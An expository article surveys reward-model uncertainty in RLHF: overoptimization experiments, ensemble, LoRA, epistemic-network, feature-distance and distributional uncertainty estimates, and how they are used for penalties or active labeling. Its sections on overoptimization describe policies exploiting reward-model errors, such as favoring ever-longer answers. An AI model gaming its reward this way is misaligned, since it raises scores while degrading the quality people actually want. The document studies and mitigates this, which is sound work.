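# Reward-model uncertainty in RLHF: limiting overoptimization and saving preference labels

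## Reward models, overoptimization and the cost of comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. People compare responses to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns from those comparisons to give any response a numerical score. The language model, called the policy, then trains to produce responses that score well. Because the reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons, some of its scores are wrong. Researchers can estimate how wrong a given score might be, and they use these estimates to keep the policy from exploiting the reward model's errors and to decide which comparisons are worth paying people to make.

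RLHF grew out of preference-based reinforcement learning, which two groups introduced independently in 2011 (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2023). Its appeal is that nobody has to write a formula for good behaviour. Such formulas are hard to get right, and an agent that maximises a slightly wrong one can reach a high score by doing something useless. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* adds that people are much better at telling a good answer from a bad one than at writing a good one. Early work applied the method to simulated robots and Atari games, and work on language models followed from about 2019.

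### From comparisons to a trained policy

The standard example is InstructGPT, a set of models that OpenAI built from GPT-3 and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). The researchers first fine-tuned GPT-3 on responses that people had written. The resulting model generated several responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and about 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses per prompt. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 preference comparisons, so each prompt yielded 6 to 36. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) had labelers choose among four responses for a similar reason, since reading the prompt takes time and extra options make more use of that time. But the comparisons from one ranking overlap a great deal. When the InstructGPT team shuffled them all into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a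 single pass, so the team had to keep each prompt's comparisons together as one training example.

The reward model is itself a language model, with a single numerical output in place of the layer that predicts the next word. To learn from comparisons it needs some assumption about how scores relate to choices, and nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

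Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are two responses, and r is the reward. If the rewards are equal, a labeler picks either response with probability 50%. If one response's reward is one point higher, the labeler picks it with probability 73%, and this rises to 95% for a three-point difference. Training makes the labelers' choices as probable as possible under the reward model by minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where y_w is the response the labeler preferred and y_l is the other one.

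Only differences enter the formula. Add ten points to every response and no prediction changes, so a raw score means nothing until someone fixes a zero point. (The InstructGPT team set the average score of the human-written responses to zero.)

The policy then trains to maximise reward, minus a charge for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model as it stood before this stage:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big) \Big]$$

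The second term is the KL penalty. Kullback-Leibler divergence is zero when the two policies give every response the same probability, and it grows as those probabilities diverge. β sets the weight of the penalty. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives two reasons for including it: it keeps the policy from collapsing onto one kind of response, and it keeps responses close to the kind the reward model was trained on.

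The usual algorithm for this step is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which samples responses from the current policy, scores them and shifts probability towards the high scorers, while limiting how far any one update can go. Best-of-n sampling needs no further training of the policy: it generates n responses and returns the one with the highest reward-model score. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does away with the separate reward model. It relies on the fact that the objective above has an exact solution, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey of the field, write as

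$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Rearranging this expresses the reward in terms of the policy's probabilities, so the comparisons can train the policy directly. DPO is simpler to run, and *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) calls it a standard alternative for open-weight models. It still assumes the Bradley-Terry model and needs the comparisons.

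### Why scores rise while quality falls

Overoptimization occurs when training keeps raising the reward model's score after true quality has stalled or begun to fall. Stiennon and colleagues observed this when they trained policies to summarize Reddit posts under a range of KL penalties and asked labelers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. With heavier optimization, the labelers' approval fell below what the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences.

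Tracing that curve in detail would take an enormous number of human labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the humans with a "gold" reward model. It had 6 billion parameters, and they treated its scores as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. Gao and colleagues then trained smaller reward models, called proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. Each proxy stands in for the gold model as an ordinary reward model stands in for people. Finally, they optimised a policy against a proxy, with PPO or best-of-n, and used the gold model only to measure the outcome.

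The proxy's score kept climbing. The gold score climbed with it for a while, flattened and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b for constants that depend on the proxy, simple formulas fit the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{PPO}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

In the best-of-n case, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b). At d = a/b it is back where it began, even though the proxy score has risen throughout. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results only up to n = 1,000, and it later predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller b. More training comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did barely better than chance.

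Random error in the proxy would not by itself make true quality fall. Suppose the proxy's score is the true score plus independent noise of equal variance, with both following a bell curve. If we choose high-scoring responses, true quality still rises, on average half as fast as the score. For quality to fall, the errors have to get worse as the policy moves away from the training data, and Gao and colleagues think this accounts for most of the decline. In their example, longer answers are always better among the training comparisons, so the reward model learns that length is good but has no data on the point where that stops being true. Training then pushes the policy past that point. Earlier summarisation work by Stiennon and colleagues showed a similar problem. When labelers had improved a summary by shortening it, their larger reward model preferred the improved version only 62.6% of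 the time, against 76.4% for people.

Optimisation also tends to find such errors even when they are rare. The exact solution above weights each response by exp(r/β), so with β at 0.1, a response whose score is half a point too high gets about 150 times the weight it should. A policy can produce a vast number of different responses, and a search for the highest score finds overestimates as readily as good answers. Accuracy on held-out comparisons is a poor guide to this problem because, as Liu and colleagues note, those comparisons come from the old distribution of responses, while the optimised policy may mostly produce responses that were rare or absent in it.

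The KL penalty is the standard defence, but it did little in this experiment. It made the gold score settle earlier, much as stopping the training early would have done, but the gold score was no higher for a given distance from the starting policy. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. More generally, the KL penalty applies to every departure from the reference policy, even into regions where the reward model has plenty of data and its scores are sound. A penalty tied to the reward model's uncertainty would fall mainly on responses whose scores are doubtful, if the uncertainty estimate were any good.

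It is less certain how far the curves apply to real systems. The gold model's labels are always consistent, unlike those of human labelers, and the setup leaves out any gap between what labelers choose and what people want. Gao and colleagues also note that reward models tend to correlate with one another, which may make a proxy a better match for a gold model than for a person. The curves probably show the pattern of overoptimization more reliably than its size. That pattern does seem to recur in practice. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*, from the course that accompanies Lambert's textbook, describes training runs that look healthy, with reward still climbing, while performance on downstream evaluations peaks and declines.

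### What a comparison costs and what it teaches

More comparisons would reduce the reward model's errors, but slowly. Stiennon and colleagues' dataset held 64,832 comparisons and took thousands of hours of labelers' time. When they varied the amount of training data between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons, each doubling added only about 1.1% to the reward model's accuracy, and the last doubling meant paying for 32,000 more comparisons.

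Lambert estimates that a serious effort to collect comparisons costs hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars. His example of a smaller contract costs about $500,000 and delivers weekly batches over six weeks, and the buyer should expect to discard a good part of the early batches. Comparisons work best when they concern responses from the current model or a closely related one, so labels that arrive late are less useful and a team can't stockpile them at leisure.

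Many teams avoid paying people for comparisons by having another language model compare the responses. In mathematics and programming, a checker can often verify the answer, so no learned reward model is needed. Liu and colleagues see such verifiable rewards as a complement to RLHF, because they cover only a narrow notion of quality and miss things like tone and helpfulness.

Some of the comparisons that a team pays for teach the reward model almost nothing. Statisticians measure what an observation contributes with Fisher information, roughly how much it narrows down the unknown parameters. For a reward model that is linear in some set of features φ of the response, Liu and colleagues give the information in one comparison as

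$$I = p\,(1-p)\,\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^{\top}$$

where p is the probability that the labeler prefers the first response and Δφ is the difference between the two responses' features. At p = 0.5 the factor p(1−p) is 0.25; at p = 0.99 it is about 0.01. Asking someone to choose between a competent answer and gibberish therefore yields about a twenty-fifth of the information in an open contest, for the same difference in features. Two nearly identical answers are also a poor purchase, since then Δφ is close to zero.

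### Too little data, or people who disagree

The formula does not account for earlier labels. If labelers have already judged a thousand similar pairs and split evenly, p is still close to one half, but another label will hardly change the reward model. The uncertainty that matters for choosing labels is the part that more data could remove, called epistemic uncertainty. It differs from label noise, which is disagreement and inconsistency in the labels themselves.

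If a reward model trained only on short answers has to score a rambling one of three thousand words, its score is an extrapolation, and the uncertainty is epistemic. People might well agree at once that the long answer is worse, and a modest number of labels on long answers would correct the score. An example in Lambert's *Lecture 8* illustrates label noise. Two chatbots each write a short poem about an optimistic goldfish, and the labeler has to say which is better. Readers will differ. A thousand more labels would give a more precise estimate of the proportion who prefer each poem, but the next reader's choice would be about as hard to predict as before.

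A single reward model's predicted preference of 50% can mean either that people are evenly divided, or that the model has no relevant data and the two scores happened to come out equal. Confusing the two does harm because label noise is common in preference data. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and in the summarisation project the researchers agreed on 73% of comparisons. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated the gold-model experiment with open models and mislabelled a quarter of their synthetic comparisons to imitate this noise. Some disagreement comes from differences in labelers' expertise and values rather than carelessness, and Liu and colleagues treat it as an open question whether a reward model should aim at the average preference at all.

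Overoptimization and labeling costs both stem largely from regions where the reward model has too little data. Estimates of epistemic uncertainty, often based on disagreement within an ensemble of reward models, identify those regions. Developers can then lower the reward of responses that fall there (an uncertainty penalty) or send those responses to labelers first (active selection). Researchers have tried both, but it is harder to establish which one developers rely on more in practice and which one benefits them more.

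## How a reward model's uncertainty is estimated

An ordinary reward model gives each response a single score, which does not show whether the model was trained on thousands of similar comparisons or none. Training searches for one setting of the model's parameters that makes the labelers' choices probable. Many other settings would fit those comparisons about equally well but give different scores to an unfamiliar response. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, observe that earlier work kept one setting and ignored the others. Epistemic uncertainty is the spread of scores across all the settings that fit the data about equally well, so a developer who keeps only one cannot measure it.

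The Bradley-Terry probability can't substitute for an uncertainty estimate, because even a prediction near 99% may be a wild extrapolation. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) formally describe an ordinary reward model as a special case of a Bayesian one. A Bayesian model gives the features of a response a probability distribution and averages over it, while an ordinary reward model puts all the probability on one value, so there is nothing to average over.

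### Ensembles of separately fine-tuned models

The most direct way to estimate a reward model's uncertainty is to train several reward models and measure how much their scores differ. Gleave and Irving made several copies of a small pretrained language model and gave each a randomly initialised final layer that outputs a reward. They then fine-tuned all of each copy's parameters on human comparisons. To make the copies differ more, they randomly chose, with equal odds and separately for each copy, whether each comparison counted double or not at all. This is a form of bootstrapping, which estimates how much a result depends on the particular data collected.

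With n members, the ensemble's score for a response is the mean of the members' scores, and its uncertainty is their standard deviation:

$$\bar r(x,y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i(x,y), \qquad u(x,y) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(r_i(x,y)-\bar r(x,y)\big)^2}$$

Bradley-Terry training fixes only the differences between scores for responses to the same prompt, so ensemble members can give different raw scores even when they agree on which response is better and by how much. Suppose three members score one response 2, 5 and 8, and a rival response 1, 4 and 7. The standard deviation is 3 for each response, but every member gives the first response a one-point lead and a 73% chance of winning. Gleave and Irving avoid this problem by taking the variance of the members' predicted probabilities for a pair. That suits active selection, where labelers judge pairs. An uncertainty penalty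 applies to a single response, so developers first have to shift the members' scores to a common zero point, or they end up penalising arbitrary offsets.

Fine-tuning an ensemble of n reward models takes n times the computation of fine-tuning one, and PPO then needs all of them in memory to score every response the policy samples. Three models of 7 billion parameters each add up to 21 billion parameters. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) argue in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* that this makes full ensembles impractical for large models. A developer with a fixed amount of memory also has to choose between several small reward models and one large one, and Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models are less prone to overoptimisation.

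There is a less obvious problem too. All the members start from the same pretrained model, and Gleave and Irving suspect that they stay too similar. Fine-tuning needs few labels precisely because it stays close to what pretraining has already learned, and that same closeness keeps the members alike. If they all inherit a mistake from pretraining, they will agree on it, and the ensemble will report low uncertainty. (Members from separate pretraining runs differ more, but few developers can pay for several such runs.)

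### Adapters and shared backbones

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) cuts the cost by freezing the pretrained weights and learning a small correction to them. For a weight matrix W₀ of size d × d, it learns two thin matrices, B of size d × r and A of size r × d, and uses

$$W = W_0 + BA, \qquad r \ll d$$

With d = 4,096 and r = 32, the correction has about 260,000 parameters, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. An ensemble needs one copy of the large model and a set of these corrections for each member. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, built a five-member ensemble this way, and the parameters they trained amounted to only 1.25% of the number in Llama2-7B. This mostly saves memory. As Zhang and colleagues point out, scoring a response still means querying every member, which slows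 policy training.

LoRA also makes the lack of diversity worse, since each member can change only a little. When Zhai and colleagues tracked an ordinary LoRA ensemble's disagreement during policy training, it rose sharply early on, which made it hard to tell good responses from the overoptimised ones that came later. They therefore added a term to the ensemble's training loss that pushes the members apart. It stacks the members' A matrices into one tall matrix, whose number of independent rows (the rank) ranges from that of a single member, if all are identical, to up to five times as many if all are different. Because rank is hard to optimise directly, the term uses the sum of the matrix's singular values as a stand-in, divided by a measure of the matrix's overall size so that training can't satisfy it by inflating the weights. With this term, disagreement rose gradually throughout policy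 training. The term adds some training time, and it makes the matrices differ without regard to where the data are thin, so only the ordinary loss on the comparisons ties the members' agreement to evidence.

Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, used one shared backbone with three linear heads. The backbone turns a response into a list of features, and each head computes its own weighted sum of them. Each response passes through the backbone only once, and each extra head adds only a few thousand parameters. Ahmed and colleagues used the lowest of the three scores as the reward, which is cautious and doesn't require calculating a variance. They trained the multi-head model for one epoch, compared with three for each member of a full ensemble, and the policies trained with the two methods performed about equally well.

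The drawback is that the heads can differ only in how they weight the features that the shared backbone extracts. If φ is the feature vector and w₁ and w₂ are two heads' weights, their scores differ by (w₁ − w₂)·φ. If the backbone gives a sound answer and a plausible but false one nearly the same φ, every head gives the two answers nearly the same score, so comparing the heads doesn't reveal the error.

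### Epistemic neural networks

A shared backbone makes a hundred members affordable. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a Google DeepMind paper, use an epistemic neural network, which takes an index Z as an input alongside the prompt and response. Each value of Z picks out a different member of the ensemble. Their reward model starts from a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model without its output layer, and three kinds of small network read its features:

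- A point-estimate head, with two hidden layers of 1,024 units, supplies the ordinary reward when Z = 0.
- 100 prior networks, with two hidden layers of 256 units each, start with random weights and never change.
- 100 differential networks, with two hidden layers of 1,024 units each, also start at random but learn from the comparisons.

For Z from 1 to 100, the reward is the sum of one prior network and its differential partner:

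$$r(x,y,Z) = p_Z(\phi) + g_Z(\phi)$$

The random networks p_Z stay fixed, so training pushes g_Z to cancel their arbitrary contribution wherever there are comparisons to fit. For responses unlike any in the data, g_Z has had no such training, so the random functions still make the heads disagree. Heads without a fixed random part can drift towards the same answer everywhere, even where they have no training data.

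In one example from the paper, the network has not yet learned from any comparisons. The prompt asks whether a remark about drinking water is positive or negative in tone, and the language model generates sixteen responses. The members disagree least about the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." and most about "positive" and "Neutral". Before training, this disagreement can only reflect how the random networks react to differences between the two responses' features. This pattern is a sensible starting point, since nearly identical answers make poor comparisons.

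After each batch of 64 comparisons, the point-estimate head and the backbone update together, as in an ordinary reward model. The differential networks then update one at a time with the backbone frozen. Each response needs one compute-heavy pass through the backbone, then a hundred light passes through the small networks. Asghari and colleagues put the added parameters at well under 5% of the original nine billion, whereas a hundred separate copies of the model would need 900 billion.

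The uncertainty estimate covers only the small networks, so it can miss a mistake in the backbone's features, which affects every member of the ensemble. Asghari and colleagues list modelling uncertainty deeper in the network as future work. They report no direct test of whether disagreement between members matches error, but they offer indirect evidence that the policy improved faster per label when the algorithm used disagreement to choose comparisons.

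### Distance from the training data

Zhang and colleagues do without an ensemble. Their method works on a reward model that someone has already trained and measures how far a response's features lie from those in the training comparisons. Let e(x,y) be the features in the model's last layer, a vector of d numbers. The uncertainty is

$$U(x,y) = b\,\sqrt{e(x,y)^{\top} M_D^{-1}\, e(x,y)}, \qquad M_D = \lambda I + \sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\sum_{y\,\in\,\{y_w^i,\,y_l^i\}} e(x_i,y)\,e(x_i,y)^{\top}$$

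The matrix M_D summarizes the features of every response in the training data, preferred or not. The constant λ keeps the matrix invertible, and b sets the scale of the uncertainty. Suppose there are only two features, λ is 1, and the training data contain 99 responses, all with features (1, 0). M_D then has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A new response with features (1, 0) gets an uncertainty of 0.1b, while one with features (0, 1) gets b, because no training response had the second feature.

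If the network is infinitely wide and its response to training meets a certain mathematical condition, the true reward provably lies within U plus a constant of the estimated reward, with a probability that depends on b. Zhang and colleagues defend these assumptions by noting that earlier work made similar ones successfully. Still, it seems safer to use U to rank responses by uncertainty than to treat it as a literal margin of error.

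Estimating the uncertainty takes very little compute. A developer inverts M_D once, and each new response then takes on the order of d² operations. For 4,096 features, that is about 17 million multiplications, far fewer than running a 7-billion-parameter model requires.

The labels affect the formula only through the features the model has learned. If labelers often preferred confident wrong answers to hesitant correct ones, the reward model would score confident wrong answers too highly, and U would be small for them because the training data contain many examples. The formula also counts each response separately, although a comparison provides information only about the difference between two responses. If both responses in every training pair are polite, politeness looks well covered, even though the comparisons provide no evidence of how much it should affect the reward.

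### Reward models that output a distribution

Other methods change what the reward model predicts. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, trained 8-billion-parameter models on HelpSteer 2, a dataset that rates responses on attributes such as helpfulness and coherence. For each attribute, the model outputs the mean and standard deviation of a bell curve, and training maximizes the probability of the actual ratings under these curves. The standard deviation therefore grows where ratings of similar responses vary, so it mainly estimates label noise.

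To estimate epistemic uncertainty, Lou and colleagues trained three of these models and took the largest gap between any two of their rewards, which again requires a full ensemble. The version with the better uncertainty estimates was also somewhat less accurate. On RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model picks the better of two responses, it scored 91.7, compared with 92.0 for an otherwise identical model that output plain scores without a spread. A third version, which also output a distribution but learned by regressing scores sampled from that distribution on the ratings, scored highest, at 92.9. With a different base model, the scores were 87.6, 88.3 and 89.9, in the same order.

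Duan and colleagues represent both label noise and epistemic uncertainty in one model. The reward is θᵀΦ, where θ describes the response and Φ holds weights shared by all responses. Both are random. The spread in θ represents label noise, and the spread in Φ represents epistemic uncertainty. Computing the exact distributions is intractable, so training fits simpler ones that explain the comparisons while staying near a starting assumption that most factors are close to zero. The method requires training and running only one large backbone.

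The reward model in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) outputs a series of quantiles instead of a bell curve. Each quantile is a value that the rating should fall below with a given probability. To learn the 90% quantile, for example, training penalizes a guess below the actual rating nine times as much as a guess the same distance above it. The median serves as the reward.

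A technique called conformal prediction then turns the quantiles into an interval, using ratings that the model has not trained on:

1. Hold out 20% of the training data.
2. For each held-out response, find the narrowest run of neighbouring gaps between quantiles, first one gap wide, then two and so on, until the run contains the actual rating. Record how many gaps that took.
3. Choose the number of gaps that was enough for about 90% of the held-out responses.
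4. For a new response, take the narrowest run of that many gaps. Its width is the uncertainty.

The resulting interval contains the rating of a new response at least 90% of the time. This guarantee holds even if the quantile estimates are poor, though the interval is then wider than necessary. It requires the new response to come from the same distribution as the held-out ones. The coverage rate is also an average over responses, so the intervals could contain the ratings of nearly all the easy responses but far fewer of the hard ones. Pan and colleagues prove a stronger result for individual responses, but it holds only as the amount of held-out data grows without limit, and it assumes that the quantile estimates converge to the true values and that the reward distribution has a single peak.

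Policy training breaks the main condition, because an optimised policy produces responses from a different distribution. The interval's width also doesn't isolate epistemic uncertainty, because an interval meant to contain individual ratings must stay wide where raters disagree, however many ratings the developer collects. The method takes little compute, since it needs only one model with some extra outputs. But it learns from numerical ratings, so a developer who has only preference comparisons can't apply it directly.

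### Do the estimates track error?

A reward model is calibrated if labelers pick a response about 70% of the time when the model gives it a 70% chance of being preferred, and likewise for other probabilities. Gleave and Irving's ensembles were well calibrated in this sense. But a model that has learned nothing is also calibrated if it assigns 50% to every pair and the responses are in random order. A harder requirement is that the ensemble's members should disagree more where the error is larger.

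We can't tell from human labels alone whether an ensemble's disagreement tracks its error, because a single choice doesn't reveal the true probability behind it. Gleave and Irving therefore trained a reward model on the full set of human comparisons of summaries that Stiennon and colleagues had collected, and treated its probabilities as the truth. They drew artificial labels from those probabilities, trained ensembles on part of the data, and measured how far each ensemble's predictions fell from the known probabilities. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42, where 1 would mean that both put the comparisons in the same order and 0 that they were unrelated. If both quantities follow a bell curve after rescaling, then for any two comparisons, the one with more disagreement also has the larger error about 58% of the time with three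 members and 62% with 42, compared with 50% for guessing.

Active selection did no better than these numbers would lead one to expect. Gleave and Irving gave a 417-million-parameter model access to about 93,000 comparisons with the labels hidden. At each step the algorithm drew sixteen at random and revealed the label of the one it rated most informative, up to a total of 4,096 labels. They tried three rules:

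- choosing the comparison with a predicted probability closest to 50%;
- choosing the one on which the members disagreed most;
- picking a member at random and choosing the comparison to which it gave the highest reward.

Over five training runs, none of the rules significantly beat random selection. Gleave and Irving attribute this mainly to poor uncertainty estimates, and their other test supports that explanation. But a benefit would also have been hard to show in this setting. Even when trained on all the labels, the model agreed with people on only about 62% of test comparisons, and the algorithm could choose only among existing pairs of summaries, all for one fairly narrow task.

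Small ensembles have a statistical problem as well. If the members' scores follow a bell curve, the relative standard error of a variance estimated from n members is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{n-1}}$$

If members' scores are normally distributed, the standard error of the variance estimate is 100% of the true variance with three members, 71% with five, 22% with 42 and 14% with a hundred. With five members, the estimate can easily fall anywhere between 0.12 and 2.8 times the true variance. If two responses have the same true variance and independent scores, one will get an estimate at least three times as large as the other nearly a third of the time. Much of the difference in estimated uncertainty between responses may therefore be due to chance when the ensemble has only five members.

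More members reduce this sampling error, but it doesn't seem to have been Gleave and Irving's main difficulty. Going from three members to 42 removed most of it, yet the correlation with true error rose only from 0.25 to 0.36. They speculate that thousands of members might be enough. That seems doubtful if the new members come from the same pretrained model, because they would probably share its mistakes. A large ensemble on one backbone, such as the epistemic neural network, measures disagreement precisely but may still miss errors that all its members share.

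Later tests are more encouraging, though several measure something other than the ensemble's disagreement. Zhai and colleagues report a lower calibration error for their diverse LoRA ensemble (0.485) than for a single fully fine-tuned reward model (0.515) on Llama2-7B, but almost no difference on a smaller model. These figures are hard to interpret. A model that assigned 50% confidence to every choice and was right 70% of the time would have an error of only 0.2, so values near 0.5 are probably due in large part to how the researchers rescaled the rewards and grouped the comparisons. The measure also uses the ensemble's average score, so it doesn't test how much the ensemble's members disagree.

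Lou and colleagues discarded responses above an uncertainty threshold and found that accuracy was higher on those that remained. Their models were also much more uncertain about arithmetic, which they used as a stand-in for unfamiliar material because language models do it badly. But a model can be bad at a task it has seen often, so this is weaker evidence about unfamiliar responses than it looks.

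Pan and colleagues ran a broader comparison. They used each method to rank test responses by uncertainty, then measured how well it predicted the ratings of the half with the lowest uncertainty. The table gives R², the share of the variation in those ratings that the predictions explain. Monte Carlo dropout estimates uncertainty by running one model several times with random parts switched off.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
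| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No uncertainty estimate (random half) | 0.357 | 0.563 | 0.850 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.369 | 0.607 | 0.863 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.395 | 0.632 | 0.881 |
| Best rival method on each dataset | 0.527 | 0.770 | 0.955 |
| Pan and colleagues' method | 0.543 | 0.794 | 0.985 |

The ensemble's advantage over a random half is small here, but R² is a poor measure of it because R² falls when a method selects responses with similar ratings, even if the predictions are close. The ensemble's mean squared error on HelpSteer is much lower, at 0.433 against 0.611. Both measures reflect the accuracy of the predictions as well as the quality of the uncertainty ranking. The test responses came from the original datasets, and Pan and colleagues acknowledge that severe distribution shift during policy training could make their intervals less reliable.

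Zhang and colleagues sampled responses from a policy every ten steps of PPO training and scored them with a 13-billion-parameter gold reward model and a 7-billion-parameter proxy. Last-layer uncertainty rose as the gap between the proxy and gold scores widened, on both dialogue and summarisation. The uncertainty from an ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models tracked the gap less closely, especially on summarisation, and using five models didn't help. Zhang and colleagues think the smaller models had learned the preferences less well, so the result is better evidence about how to allocate a fixed number of parameters than about ensembles in general.

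Part of the match may also arise because the gap and the distance from the training data both grow as the policy moves away from its starting point. The uncertainty estimate could therefore rise with the gap even if it were a poor guide to which of two responses from the same training step has the inflated score. A penalty based on such an estimate works much like a KL penalty.

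## One estimate, two opposite uses: caution and exploration

Knowing that a reward model is unsure about a response does not settle what to do with that response. Suppose five reward models, with a common zero point, score two responses to the same prompt:

| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

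All five models score A close to 2. Three score B well above A, and two score it below. If the developer is about to train a policy on these scores and can't buy more labels, it makes sense to lower B's reward, because its high average may be an error that the policy would exploit. If labelers are still available, it makes sense to show them B, because it might be much better than A. The developer would subtract the spread in B's scores from its average in the first case and add it in the second.

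### Mean, worst case and variance penalty

Coste and colleagues compare three rules for turning n scores into one reward:

$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i, \qquad R_{\text{worst}} = \min_i r_i, \qquad R_{\text{var}} = R_{\text{mean}} - \lambda s^2, \qquad s^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(r_i - R_{\text{mean}}\big)^2$$

The mean is 2.0 for A and 2.6 for B, so a policy trained on the mean learns to prefer B. Averaging reduces the effect of one model's mistake but otherwise ignores how much the models disagree.

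The worst-case rule gives A a reward of 1.9 and B a reward of 1, so it favours A. A low score from one model is enough to hold a response back, and adding a model to the ensemble can lower the reward but never raise it.

For the variance penalty, s² is 0.004 for A and 1.84 for B. With λ = 0.5, A stays at about 2.00 and B falls to 1.68, so A wins again. The result depends on λ, and B would still win with any value below about 0.33. (Dividing by n − 1 instead of n would raise B's variance to 2.3 and lower its reward to 1.45.)

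### One formula with two signs

All three rules follow from a formula that Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) derive in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*. They treat a response's reward as a random quantity with distribution p, which here gives each of the five scores a probability of one fifth. They look for the single number that should replace the reward in the usual KL-penalised objective.

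For the cautious version, imagine an adversary who can swap p for a gloomier distribution Q but has to pay for the change:

$$\tilde r_- = \min_Q \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, p) \Big\}$$

The adversary's best choice is Q(r) = p(r)exp(−r/β)/M, where M is the average of exp(−r/β) under p. The logarithm of Q/p is then −r/β − log M. Averaging this under Q and multiplying by β gives the KL cost, −E_Q[r] − β log M. Adding E_Q[r] cancels the first term and leaves an effective reward of −β log M. In the example with β = 1, the adversary raises the weight on the two models that give B low rewards from 40% to 89%, and B's effective reward is 1.81.

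The optimistic version starts from the exact solution to the RLHF objective, which weights each response by exp(r/β). Hahami and colleagues interpret that weight as the probability that the response is optimal. When r is uncertain, they average the weight over p, then find the fixed reward that would have produced the same weight. This gives β log E[exp(r/β)]. High rewards dominate an average of exponentials, so the result is never below the mean. For B it is 3.29. The two versions differ only in sign:

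$$\tilde r_{\pm} = \pm\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{\pm r/\beta}\big]$$

If p is a bell curve with mean μ and variance s², the average of exp(tr) is exp(μt + s²t²/2). Setting t = ±1/β gives

$$\tilde r_{\pm} = \mu \pm \frac{s^2}{2\beta}$$

The minus version includes the three rules as special cases. When β is very large, the penalty for changing p is so high that the adversary leaves it almost unchanged, and the effective reward approaches the mean. When β is close to zero, the penalty nearly vanishes, so all the weight moves to the lowest score, which gives the worst-case rule. For a bell curve, the formula is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β).

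| Rule (β = 1 where it applies) | A | B | Favours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 2.00 | 2.60 | B |
| Worst case | 1.90 | 1.00 | A |
| Minus version, exact | 2.00 | 1.81 | A |
| Minus version, bell curve | 2.00 | 1.68 | A |
| Plus version, exact | 2.00 | 3.29 | B |
| Plus version, bell curve | 2.00 | 3.52 | B |

Five scores in two clumps do not form a bell curve, and the approximation gets worse as β shrinks. At β = 0.1, it gives B a reward of −6.6, although no model scored B below 1. The exact formula gives 1.09. The variance penalty can also lower the reward when a model raises its score. If the first model raised its score for B from 4 to 10, the exact reward would rise from 1.81 to 1.83, but the bell-curve version would fall from 1.68 to −1.68, because an unusually high score also increases the variance. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the bell-curve version for small ensembles,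 since the exact one is sensitive to a single low score and a handful of models provides little information about the distribution's finer shape.

They also use one β for both the policy's KL penalty and the adversary's costs, though they note that the two coefficients needn't be equal. Linking them sensibly gives a policy with a weaker KL penalty a larger uncertainty penalty, but the resulting values are harder to accept. Coste and colleagues ran PPO with a KL weight of 0.01, for which the formula gives λ = 50, yet the value that worked best in their best-of-n experiments was 0.5. Hahami and colleagues suggest that a hand-tuned λ may be compensating for badly calibrated variance estimates.

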